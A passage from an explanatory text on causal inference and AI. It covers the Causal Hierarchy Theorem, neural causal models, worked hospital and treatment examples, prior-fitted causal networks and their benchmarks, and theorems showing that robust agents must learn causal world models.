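| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each combination of X and Y again has probability 1/4. In both models, the recovery rate is 1/2 under do(X = 0) and under do(X = 1), and setting Y from outside does not change X. The two models therefore give the same result for every possible experiment.

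A patient who took the treatment and died has U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 in both models. In the no-effect model, the patient would also have died without the treatment, so the probability of survival without it is 0. In the help-and-harm model, that probability is 1, so the treatment killed the patient. Someone deciding whether the doctor was to blame would reach opposite conclusions under the two models, which no trial can distinguish.

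### Why collapse has measure zero

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are typical. If a causal model is drawn at random, the probability that any level collapses into a lower one is zero. This holds for every smooth probability distribution over models, meaning one that does not concentrate probability on individual models or thin slices of the space of models.

In the formal version, models that agree at all three levels count as one. Each group of matching models corresponds to a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, which are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space. Together, the groups fill a solid region of that space. The cases of collapse have measure zero, which means they take up no volume in it, just as a line takes up no area in a square.

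The two-variable case shows why. Suppose treatment (X) comes before recovery (Y), so only X can affect Y. There are four ways a patient might respond: recover in any case, die in any case, recover only with the treatment, or recover only without it. Patients of each kind may or may not take the treatment, which makes eight groups. Their shares add up to 1, so seven numbers are enough to answer every question at all three levels. Observation supplies three numbers, because the shares of the four combinations of X and Y also add up to 1. Trials add two more, the recovery rates with and without treatment, but the resulting five numbers normally aren't enough to determine all seven.

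One half of the general proof covers association and intervention. Here a rival model always exists, so the word "almost" is unnecessary. If some variable in the true model affects another, one can build a rival in which a single background variable sets all the observed variables and none of them affects any other.

In the headache example, the true equation for pain was Y := U − 2X, under which the tablet halves average pain. The equation Y := 1 + U/2 produces the same records, but under it the tablet has no effect, and average pain is 3 whether or not people take it. The equation Y := 2 + 2X also produces the same records, but under it the tablet doubles average pain. If the true model contains no effects, the rival model must include one that does not show up in the observed data, as the hidden-benefit model does.

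The second half of the proof, for intervention and counterfactuals, is harder because adding or removing an effect usually changes the result of some experiment, so the change has to cancel out. Ibeling and Icard, who both worked on the original theorem, give a small example of how to do this in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021). In a version with round numbers, nobody in a population of 1,000 takes a treatment, and 500 people would recover with or without it, while the other 500 would die either way. The rival model moves ten people out of each group, so that ten of these twenty would recover only with the treatment and ten only without it. Every experiment still ends with 500 recoveries, but the probability that a person would recover with the treatment and die without it rises from 0 to 1%.

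Such a swap requires some randomness. For the two-variable case, Ibeling and Icard show that it is possible if, among people who go without the treatment, some but not all recover, and some but not all would recover with it. This condition fails only if one of the shares involved is exactly 0 or exactly 1, so the exceptions take up no volume.

### An exception: deterministic systems

The exceptions do exist. In one from Bareinboim and colleagues, a coin toss U sets X, and Y copies X:

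X := U

Y := X

Suppose X is a light switch and Y is a lamp. In experiments, the lamp is on whenever somebody sets the switch to "on" and off whenever somebody sets it to "off". Any model that agrees with these results must make Y equal to X in every case, because an exception with positive probability would change an experimental result. The counterfactual level therefore collapses into the level of intervention, since the experimental results are enough to show that a lamp that is on now would have been off if the switch had been off.

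Ibeling and Icard note that the same is true of any fully deterministic system with finitely many variables. Each experiment then has only one possible outcome, and these outcomes combine into a joint answer in only one way. The level of intervention still does not collapse into association, since someone who only watched the switch and the lamp could not rule out that a hidden timer controls both.

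Exactly deterministic systems may be rare, but nearly deterministic ones are not, and in them the causal hierarchy nearly collapses. If 99% of patients recover with a treatment and 1% without it, then at least 98% would recover with the treatment but not without it. The theorem concerns exact answers to every question, but an approximate answer to one question is often enough for a decision. The fact that exact collapse has measure zero does not establish how often such approximate answers are available.

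### Neural causal models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a neural network cannot learn every causal model from observations alone, however large the network is and however many observations it has. A large enough network can approximate any function as closely as one likes, but the paper distinguishes what a network can express from what it can learn from a given kind of data. Bengio, a co-author, had argued with Pearl about learning from data a year earlier.

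They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose background variables are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1. They prove that for every structural causal model whose observed variables have finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels. To build one, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each way a case can turn out under the different actions, and make each segment's length equal to the probability of that kind of case. The networks then output the values that match the segment the random number falls into.

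So neural networks are expressive enough. But Xia and colleagues also prove a neural version of the hierarchy theorem: for almost every true model, some neural causal model matches all the observations and still gives wrong answers about interventions.

Xia and colleagues use an invented study of diet and blood pressure as their example. In the records, 37.5% of people who eat a lot of vegetables have high blood pressure, compared with 69.6% of people who do not. They write down four neural causal models that reproduce these records exactly. For each model, the table gives the share of the population that would have high blood pressure if everyone ate a lot of vegetables, and if nobody did, calculated from the model's equations.

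| Model | Everyone eats a lot of vegetables | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Network with no confounder | 37.5% | 69.6% |
| Network in which blood pressure affects diet | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Network built to give the highest figure for the vegetable diet | 64.8% | 30.5% |
| Network built to give the lowest figure for the vegetable diet | 21.1% | 30.5% |

The diet lowers blood pressure in the true model, does nothing in one of the networks and more than doubles the number of people with high blood pressure in another. Since all four networks already fit the data perfectly, more data of this kind or a larger network would not help choose between them.

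The records still narrow down the answer. People who already eat a lot of vegetables would have the same blood pressure if everybody did, and those among them with high blood pressure make up 21.1% of the population. Only the outcomes of the 43.8% who do not eat a lot of vegetables are unknown. In any model that fits the records, the share of the population that would have high blood pressure must therefore lie between 21.1% and 64.8%.

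Xia and colleagues then show that a network can sometimes determine the effect of an action if researchers supply the causal graph. To check whether it can, they train two networks that obey the graph and fit the observations, one to make the estimated effect as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. If the two estimates match, the graph and the data together determine the effect; otherwise they do not. With unlimited data and perfect training, this test is always correct.

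The researchers tested it on eight simulated systems. In the four where theory predicts a unique answer, the gap slowly closed during training. In the other four, it grew and stayed large. They also fitted an ordinary generative model to the four systems with a unique answer, treating the observed association as the effect. With more data, this model matched the observations better, but it got the effect right only in the one system where the association equals the effect. The simulations were small, and because the researchers supplied the correct graph, the results show only that a neural network can use causal assumptions it is given.

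### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits what any system, whatever its design, can conclude from observational data alone. The no-effect, hidden-benefit and help-and-harm models are all explicit structural causal models. Without further assumptions, neither a neural network nor a researcher who knows all of Pearl's theory can use the records to choose between them. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, no amount of computing time or memory changes this. An explicit model gives a system an advantage only if it contains correct assumptions, which the builders supplied or the system learned from other sources. The theorem therefore supports Pearl's first premise but gives no reason to prefer model-based representations to neural networks as such.

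In a passage of *The Book of Why* that Xia and colleagues quote, Pearl denies that deep learning can answer questions about interventions. His denial covers only systems that use only data at the level of association and have no causal model. Many AI systems do not fit that description. Agents learn from their own actions, and text often describes causes or reports the results of experiments, so even a system that only reads can receive information from the levels above association. The theorem does not establish how much of this information a system will extract.

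When the levels do not collapse, at least one higher-level question remains open, but not necessarily all of them. Lower-level data may still determine some effects and place narrow bounds on others, and a few plausible assumptions can settle many more. In a footnote, Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

The phrase "almost all" can also be questioned. A set of models has measure zero only relative to a way of weighting models, and real systems need not follow a smooth distribution. Engineers often build deterministic mechanisms, for example, even though these have measure zero under such a distribution. Ibeling and Icard mention that statisticians have criticised measure-based arguments for depending on the choice of weighting, and they prove a version of the second half of the theorem that does not depend on it.

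Their version uses topology, the mathematics of closeness, instead of volume, and relies on a link between topology and what data can confirm. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests, run on more and more data, is certain in the long run to accept it when it is true and always keeps the risk of accepting it when it is false below a fixed limit. They show that no part of the set of systems in which counterfactuals collapse into interventions is verifiable in this sense, even for someone who can sample from every conceivable experiment. Experiments therefore cannot confirm any assumption strong enough to settle all counterfactual questions, even if we know the order in time of all the variables.

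Such assumptions have to come from somewhere else, possibly from a preference for simple explanations. Of the three treatment models, only the no-effect model explains the even split in the records without a coincidence. In the other two, the treatment matters, but the numbers happen to balance so exactly that no association appears. A learner that assumes such coincidences do not occur would choose the no-effect model, and would usually be right if exact balance is rare. Its success would depend on the assumption as well as the data. This assumption is an inductive bias of the kind Bengio and Pearl discussed. Researchers are still looking for suitable assumptions at the counterfactual level, where, as *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) explains, the task is to find out whether all the models that satisfy them give the same answer.

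### Is there a separate counterfactual level?

In September 2019, the philosopher Tim Maudlin published a mostly favourable review of Pearl and Mackenzie's book but objected to its treatment of counterfactuals as a separate third level. He argued that causal and counterfactual claims are too closely connected for anyone to understand one without the other. Someone who says that a tablet relieves headaches is already saying something about how a person would feel with it and without it. On this view, anyone who understands interventions would also have reached the third level.

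Pearl replied five days later on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019). He accepted that one can describe interventions in counterfactual terms, but argued that one doesn't need to. To predict the average result of an action in a population, one can remove arrows from a causal diagram and compute the answer without mentioning what would have happened to any individual. One can then check the answer in a randomised trial. Some counterfactual questions, however, cannot be expressed using do(x). Pearl's examples are whether a drug caused a particular man's death and whether an employer is guilty of sex discrimination in hiring.

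The theorem, published a year later, provides a stronger reply. The no-effect and help-and-harm models predict the same result for every experiment but give opposite answers about the patient who died. This would be impossible if the counterfactual level had no content of its own. The two levels therefore contain different information, and the theorem shows that this is true for almost all systems.

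This does not refute all of Maudlin's objection. Maudlin made a claim about thinking, and it may be true that no one could understand what an intervention is without some understanding of counterfactuals. The theorem concerns only which answers follow from which others. It also need not persuade a sceptic who doubts that a question has any meaning if no experiment could settle it. Such a sceptic could regard the two models as different descriptions of the same facts. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the statistician Philip Dawid as someone who has questioned the counterfactual level.

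But experiments can answer some counterfactual questions, as another invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Patients choose between an AI physician, which cannot explain its decisions, and a human doctor. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the human. Yet 89% would survive if everyone went to the AI, and 94% if everyone went to the human. The table groups patients by the choice they would make for themselves.

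| Patients who would choose | Share of all patients | Survive with the AI | Survive with the human doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| The human doctor | 25% | 85% | 80% |

Each group does better with the option it would not have chosen. Assigning patients to that option would save 95% of them, slightly more than sending everyone to the human doctor. The 85% and 98% in the table are counterfactual, because they describe how patients who would choose one treatment would do with the other.

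Researchers can measure these quantities by asking patients what they would choose and then assigning the treatment at random. With only two treatments, researchers can also calculate them from ordinary records combined with an ordinary trial. If everyone went to the AI, 88.75% of all patients would survive. In the records, patients who choose the AI and survive make up 67.5% of the total. The remaining 21.25% must come from the quarter of patients who would have chosen the human doctor, so 85% of that group would survive with the AI.

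Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, use the term "counterfactual randomization" for experiments that record a person's natural choice before overriding it. They define two new classes of causal model between the second and third levels, with assumptions that researchers can test in such experiments. Experiments can therefore measure some counterfactual quantities, but not all. They cannot measure the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment and die without it, because no randomised experiment can sample both outcomes for the same person.

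## How a causal model turns data into answers about actions

Observational data alone almost never determine what an action would do, so answering that question also requires assumptions about causes. Pearl describes a procedure, which he calls an inference engine, that takes three inputs: assumptions, usually in the form of a causal graph; a query, such as the effect of X on Y; and data. It uses the assumptions and the query to derive a formula, called the estimand, that expresses the answer in terms of quantities that can be estimated from the data. It then applies the formula to the data to produce an estimate with a margin of error. It also reports fit indices, which measure how well the data agree with the assumptions.

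Sometimes no formula exists, because two models can satisfy the assumptions and match the data but give different answers. The query is then not identifiable, and the engine reports failure instead of a number.

### One table, two graphs

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease. X is 1 for patients who received a treatment, Y is 1 for those who recovered, and Z is 1 for those with high blood pressure.

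| Blood pressure | Treated? | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (Z = 1) | Yes | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |
| High (Z = 1) | No | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Normal (Z = 0) | Yes | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Normal (Z = 0) | No | 400 | 320 | 0.8 |

Of the 500 treated patients, 290 recovered (a rate of 0.58), compared with 360 of the 500 untreated patients (0.72). Within each blood pressure group, the recovery rate was ten percentage points higher for treated patients, even though the overall rates make the treatment look harmful.

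Suppose first that nurses measured blood pressure before the treatment, and that doctors mostly treated patients with high readings. Blood pressure is then a confounder, with arrows to both treatment and recovery. If there are no others, the engine returns the adjustment formula:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

This weights each group's recovery rate by the group's share of all patients, which is one half. With treatment, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. Without it, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60, so the hospital should treat everyone.

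Suppose that the treatment itself raises blood pressure, and that nothing else affects both the treatment and the other variables. The arrow between X and Z points the other way, and the difference between the raw recovery rates, 0.58 with treatment and 0.72 without, is the treatment's effect. The treatment directly improves recovery by 10 points, but it also raises the share of patients with high blood pressure from 20% to 80%. High blood pressure lowers recovery by 40 points, so this increase lowers the overall recovery rate by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. The net effect is a loss of 14 points, so the hospital should treat nobody.

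In a third case, doctors also considered how frail a patient looked, which affects recovery but which nobody recorded. The effect is then not identifiable. The records show only that between 29% and 79% of patients would recover if everyone received the treatment, and between 36% and 86% if nobody did. The treatment could lower the recovery rate by as much as 57 percentage points or raise it by as much as 43.

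We cannot tell from the records which of the first two graphs is right, because both have an arrow between every pair of variables, and such a graph fits any table. Pearl explains that the fit index is then empty and the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. A graph with missing arrows may not fit the data. For example, if the treatment worked only through blood pressure, treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure would recover equally often, and the table is evidence against this.

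A fitted function helps with the estimation step. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient instead of one, there would be about a million kinds of patient, and most would not appear in the records. A neural network can estimate recovery rates for the missing kinds from those of similar patients. Pearl says that deep learning excels at this step, though mostly without a causal formula to guide it. But the network would learn the same four recovery rates from the hospital's table whichever graph was true. The graphs differ in how to weight those rates, and a more accurate fit would not show which weights to use.

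In larger graphs, it can be hard to see which variables to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that the variables block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and that none of them be an effect of the treatment. If no set of variables meets this criterion, the rules of the do-calculus may still turn the query into a formula without do(x). Researchers have proved that if these rules fail, no other method can succeed without stronger assumptions.

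### What data can reveal about the graph

Arrows can connect every pair of the hospital's three variables in six ways without creating a loop, and all six fit the table perfectly. Since recovery comes last, only two are plausible. The hospital could decide between them by assigning the treatment by coin toss. If blood pressure came before treatment, half of each group would have high blood pressure. If the treatment raises blood pressure, 80% of the treated group and 20% of the untreated group would have it.

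Observational data reveal more about a causal graph when some of its arrows are missing. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a bell rings if at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent overall, but not among the cases in which the bell rings, because if one coin is tails, the other must be heads. The pattern would be different if the bell caused both coin results or lay between them in a causal chain. A search program can therefore conclude that the arrows run from the coins to the bell.

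This reasoning assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, and that variables never appear independent by coincidence. Changing the hospital example shows what happens if the second assumption is false. Suppose the treatment raises the share of patients with high blood pressure from 20% to 45%, instead of 80%. The loss through blood pressure is then 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, which exactly cancels the direct benefit, so 72% of patients recover with or without treatment. The program would find that treatment and recovery are independent overall but not among patients with the same blood pressure, as with the coins. It would then infer that recovery causes high blood pressure. With limited data, a near-cancellation can have the same result.

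With only two variables, there are no such patterns to use. *FoundCause* (2026) explains that methods for this case rely on signals such as nonlinearity and the shape of the random variation. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and Y equals X plus 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. The spread of Y is the same for every value of X, but the spread of X depends on Y. If Y is 0 or 3, X is certain, but if Y is 1 or 2, X has two possible values. If we assume that an effect is a function of its cause plus noise that has the same distribution whatever the cause's value, X must be the cause. This method fails if the relationship is a straight line and both X and the noise follow a normal distribution, because both directions then fit equally well.

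*FoundCause* presents a neural network trained on simulated causal models to predict causal arrows and hidden confounders directly from a table of data. Its developers tested it on 14 real and partly simulated datasets, and on real pairs of variables with a known causal direction. It tended to err on the pairs that the benchmark weights more heavily.

In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) review many such networks and note that observational data can generally narrow the graph down only to a class of graphs that imply the same independences. If a network returns a single graph, its choice within that class must therefore depend on something else, such as which graphs were common in its training. One early network did poorly on kinds of causal structure missing from its training, and improved with more varied training.

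### Circuits compiled from causal graphs

*Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) explains how to compile a chosen causal graph into an arithmetic circuit, a function made of a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. The circuit's inputs are the probabilities in the model and a set of switches that select the event of interest.

For the hospital graph in which blood pressure comes first, the circuit computes the probability that a patient receives the treatment and recovers as

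0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.29

Each product multiplies a group's share of patients by its treatment rate and its recovery rate. To find out what would happen if everyone received the treatment, we set both treatment rates to 1:

0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.70

For the graph in which treatment raises blood pressure, the circuit is different:

0.5 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.29

Here the first 0.5 is the overall treatment rate, and setting it to 1 gives 0.58. The two circuits give the same probabilities for everything in the records but different results for the intervention, because the treatment rate appears at a different point in each.

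A compiled circuit has the form of a function, but a single circuit can answer questions about observing or setting any of its variables. So it combines the speed of a function with the versatility that Darwiche's 2017 paper attributed to models.

The 2022 paper describes a compilation method that can make circuits exponentially smaller. In a structural causal model, the inputs to an equation completely determine its output. Earlier methods could use this fact to simplify a circuit only if the equations were specified, but in causal inference people usually know only the graph. The newer method works even when the equations are unknown, as long as they are known to exist.

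Darwiche illustrates the gain with a family of graphs that contain n variables of one kind, n of another and n² of a third. Finding one particular effect by adjustment would mean adjusting for n − 1 variables. If n is 30 and each variable has two values, the formula has about 537 million terms. The circuit grows only in proportion to n², and thus to the number of variables.

The numbers in the circuit still have to come from data. If some variables are hidden, the circuit will calculate an effect from any set of numbers that fits the data, so the user must first check that the effect is identifiable. Darwiche leaves counterfactual questions to future work.

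### Networks pretrained on simulated causal models

Since 2025, researchers have also built networks that estimate effects without receiving a graph. These extend TabPFN, a neural network that takes a whole table of data as input and predicts a missing column for new rows, with no further training. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, train a similar network to predict the results of interventions. They repeat four steps for millions of simulated worlds:

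1. Draw a structural causal model at random.
2. Use it to generate a table of observational data.
3. Set the treatment from outside, as do(x) requires, and generate the outcomes.
4. Give the network the observational table and train it to predict the outcomes from step 3.

The network has 7.3 million parameters and took 48 hours to train on one graphics processor. A user supplies a table of observational data and gets a probability distribution over outcomes for each treatment.

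Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than standard prediction methods, including a network they had trained on the same simulated worlds to predict observed outcomes instead of outcomes under intervention. That comparison suggests that Do-PFN's advantage came from its training target and not just from experience with causal data. Do-PFN also did about as well as methods that received the true graph. For one of the six graphs, a hidden confounder makes the effect unidentifiable, and Do-PFN gave a wide range of possible outcomes, about as wide as it should have been.

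These results do not conflict with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the training data include simulated interventions and the predictions depend on the user's data coming from a world like those in the simulator.

Suppose an ideal network of this kind learned from a simulator in which our two graphs are equally common and equally likely to produce the hospital table. The table gives no reason to favour either graph, so the best prediction averages their answers, giving a recovery rate of 0.64 with treatment and 0.66 without. The network would predict almost no average effect, although the true effect is either a gain of 10 percentage points or a loss of 14. Its predictions would favour treatment if blood pressure came first in more than about 58% of the simulated worlds that produce this table, and no treatment otherwise. Data from more patients would not change this, so the recommendation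 would depend on how common the simulator's developers made each graph, which the user may not know.

The first three networks of this type make different choices, which Stith and colleagues compare.

| Network | Parameters | Assumption in the simulator | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | 7.3 million | Hidden confounders may exist, so some effects are not identifiable | Distribution of outcomes under each treatment |
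| CausalPFN | 20 million | The recorded variables account for all confounding | Average outcome under each treatment |
| CausalFM | 2.7 million | One of three settings, each with its own version of the network | Distribution of the treatment's effect |

CausalPFN's developers proved that its estimate converges to the true value as the data grow if and only if that value is identifiable under the simulator's assumptions. Given the hospital table, an ideal version would adjust for blood pressure and recommend treatment. That would be wrong if the treatment raises blood pressure. CausalFM leaves more of this decision to people. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which introduced it, says that practitioners should use their knowledge of the subject to establish that an effect is identifiable, and treats the rest as ordinary statistical learning. Pearl's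 engine has the same division of labour.

Stith and colleagues tested all three on a benchmark based on the effect of a job-training programme on earnings. The table compares them with a T-learner, a standard method that fits one function to participants and another to non-participants, then compares the two functions' predictions. The errors are percentages of the true average effect.

| Method | Error, larger dataset | Error, smaller dataset | Median time |
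|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| T-learner, including tuning | 28% | 4% | 1,803 seconds |

CausalPFN was about as accurate as the T-learner at predicting effects for individuals, and about 100 times faster. Do-PFN and CausalFM underestimated the average effect so much that their estimates were close to zero. Allowing for hidden confounders may have shrunk Do-PFN's estimate, but this does not explain CausalFM's, because the researchers used the version of CausalFM that assumes no hidden confounders.

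The benchmark generates earnings from recorded variables alone, so CausalPFN's main assumption is true by construction. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method estimates an effect when the assumptions hold. Stith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test CausalPFN's main assumption in practice. Cresswell, one of the researchers, also helped develop CausalPFN.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, test whether the networks cope with changes in the available information. They simulate 40 worlds and show each one to the methods in four ways. The true effect stays the same, but each view includes a different kind of helpful variable and so requires a different formula:

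- The confounder itself, which allows ordinary adjustment.
- A mediator that carries the whole effect. One measures how the treatment changes the mediator and how the mediator changes the outcome, then combines the two.
- An instrument, which affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, if random invitations raise the share of people treated by 40 points and recovery by 4 points, the treatment raises recovery by 4/40, or 10 points, among those who respond to the invitation.
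- Two noisy measurements of a hidden confounder.

The researchers also built methods that follow Pearl's division of labour, in which an explicit formula determines what to estimate and TabPFN estimates it. These methods had the lowest error in three of the four views, and CausalFM had the lowest error in the view with the instrument.

In a second test, Jung and colleagues altered each world in two ways. One change reversed the confounder's influence but left the treatment effect unchanged, so a good estimate should stay the same. The other doubled the treatment effect. CausalPFN's estimates often changed when the effect had not, and Do-PFN's did not track the effect when it doubled. The methods with explicit formulas generally did better in both cases.

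This is good evidence for keeping the choice of formula separate from estimation, with two qualifications. First, the researchers chose the formulas to suit worlds they had built themselves, which gave the formulas an advantage. CausalPFN and Do-PFN received the extra variables as ordinary columns, with nothing to show which was an instrument or a noisy measurement, and may not have been trained for such cases. Second, the advantage was less consistent on other data. In three real randomised trials, the researchers used each method to estimate the treatment's effect on something measured before treatment began, which must be zero. A method based on TabPFN came closest in two trials and CausalFM in the third.

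Later networks let users state more of their assumptions. *Use What You Know* (2026) describes one that accepts partial knowledge of the causal graph. Stith and colleagues report that this makes its estimates considerably better. Its simulator draws between 2 and 52 variables and connects them at random, which is a strong assumption about the world. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) presents a network for cases with hidden confounding. The user says how strong the confounding might be, and the network returns a lower and upper bound on the effect. In the hospital's third case, such bounds could be narrower than the range from −57 to +43 points, but only because the user had limited how much frailty could matter.

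A simulator can also generate both outcomes for the same simulated person, with and without treatment, which no real study can do. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) proposes training a network on both. Random influences that affect both outcomes equally then cancel in the difference, so the network can learn the effect from fewer people. But no ordinary trial can determine how the two outcomes vary together, which is a counterfactual question, so any prediction that depends on that relationship comes partly from the simulator.

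All these networks are functions by Darwiche's test, since they produce an estimate in one pass. *DCD-PFN* (2026), which introduces a network for learning causal graphs, describes Do-PFN and CausalFM as "black-box fitting". But causal models determined everything in their training, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that Do-PFN may first work out the causal structure and then make the appropriate adjustment. They leave it to future research to check this by looking inside the network.

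### Does causal inference need its own language?

Pearl has long insisted that causal and statistical analysis are fundamentally different, and that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The statistician Andrew Gelman has called it "baffling" that Pearl and his colleagues wrap statistical problems in a causal structure. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) quotes both and argues that ordinary probability theory is enough to answer causal questions.

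They write down one probability distribution that covers both the observed world and the world in which somebody acts. In the hospital example, Z, X and Y describe the patients in the records, and Z\*, X\* and Y\* describe patients under a new policy that fixes X\*. The modeller then states what the two worlds have in common. If blood pressure comes before treatment, Z\* has the same distribution as Z, and Y\* depends on X\* and Z\* just as Y depends on X and Z. The rules of probability then give 0.70 with treatment and 0.60 without. If treatment instead raises blood pressure, Z\* depends on X\* just as Z depends on X, and the results are 0.58 and 0.72. On this view, do(x) is a convenient abbreviation for such statements.

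Mlodozeniec and colleagues concede Pearl's point that simply comparing treated and untreated people can give the wrong answer, and that correct answers require substantial assumptions beyond the observed distribution. They also accept that graphs need special care when used to work out the effects of actions. In ordinary probabilistic modelling, one can replace a Bayesian network with any other that implies the same independences, but here such a replacement can change the answer, as it does with the two hospital graphs. They consider Pearl's tools useful and don't propose to abandon them.

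Pearl's side has also made concessions. In 1994, Balke and Pearl proposed computing counterfactuals with a "twin network", which puts the actual and the hypothetical world into a single probabilistic model. In 2009, Pearl restated the distinction as one between associational and causal concepts. He called a concept associational if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, so a distribution that also covers a hypothetical world is already causal. Gelman agrees that data analysis cannot solve causal problems without substantive assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is mostly about words, and they seem to be right on the points that affect an answer.

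Other ways of formalising causation need a similar link between observed data and the effects of actions. *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) compares three approaches. In the potential outcomes framework, common in statistics, the link is the assumption that a person's recorded outcome is the one they would have had if somebody had assigned them the treatment they took. With structural equations and causal graphs, the link is modularity, which means that an action replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. Dawid's approach avoids counterfactuals but, as Wang and colleagues note, it also relies on mechanisms that stay the same when somebody intervenes.

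A practical disagreement about counterfactuals remains. Suppose a friend took an aspirin, and we want to know how long her headache would have lasted with a larger dose. In a structural causal model, all the background variables keep their values in the hypothetical case. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that some of them should not, because the amount of active ingredient varies slightly from tablet to tablet and the larger dose would have been a different tablet. They would let the modeller decide which variables the actual and hypothetical cases share. A defender of structural models could reply that the model can include a separate background variable for each tablet. Either way, someone has to decide what would have stayed the same, because the data do not determine it.

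Under Pearl's argument about AI, a machine can therefore reason about actions without the do(x) notation or an explicit causal graph, as long as it represents in some form what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged.

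## Theorems that capable agents must have learned a model

An agent may be able to act well without reasoning about the effects of its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by continuously sensing and acting, with no internal representation of their surroundings. Agents trained without an explicit model have since learned a wide range of tasks.

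Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind limit the scope of Brooks's view. Each makes an assumption about how well an agent performs, but none about its design or training. The proofs show how to work out a model of the environment from the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

### Agents that cope with changed conditions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that face distribution shifts. In one example, a doctor who judges patients' risk from their symptoms and history moves to a ward where everyone has already received some treatment. The treatment has cured some diseases and caused side effects, so familiar symptoms may now mean something else. The doctor cannot experiment with random decisions and has to adjust using existing knowledge.

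In the formal version, an agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the result is. Its regret is how far its average utility falls below the best possible average. The shifts are interventions that set a variable to a fixed value, or change it by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding a constant. A shift can also mix interventions, applying one to some cases and another to the rest.

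The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision affects the utility but not the environment. Classifying an image fits this description, but steering a robot does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended to such cases.
- The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that is not told needs at least as much knowledge.
- No single decision is best under all conditions. Otherwise the agent could ignore its environment.

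If an agent has no regret under any of these shifts, then for almost all such tasks its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. In one exception, a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average, so it never affects the best decision.

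The proof uses the agent's decisions under carefully chosen shifts. Suppose X and Y are diseases that nobody can observe directly, and the agent decides whether patients get a painkiller. Giving the painkiller gains 2 points for a patient with Y and loses 1 point for a patient without Y. An observer who knows these values wants to find p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), the share of patients who would have Y if doctors cured everyone of X. Under this intervention, the average gain from the painkiller is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. If the agent gives it, the observer learns only that p is at least 1/3.

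To find p exactly, the observer asks about a mixture in which doctors cure only X in a share q of the patients and both diseases in the rest. The average gain is now 3pq − 1, so a perfect agent gives the painkiller only if q is at least 1/(3p). If the agent switches at q = 2/3, then p = 1/2. The observer then asks the same questions about a population in which everyone has X. If the agent switches at q = 1/2, the share with Y is 2/3. Having X makes Y more common, so the causal graph must contain a path from X to Y, even though nobody has measured either disease.

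An imperfect agent makes the observer's estimates less precise. With a regret of up to 0.1 points, the agent in the first case could switch at any point between q = 0.6 and q = 0.73, and the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.56. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the errors grow in proportion to the regret. These errors can hide weak effects, so the recovered graph may lack some arrows, but it contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under such shifts.

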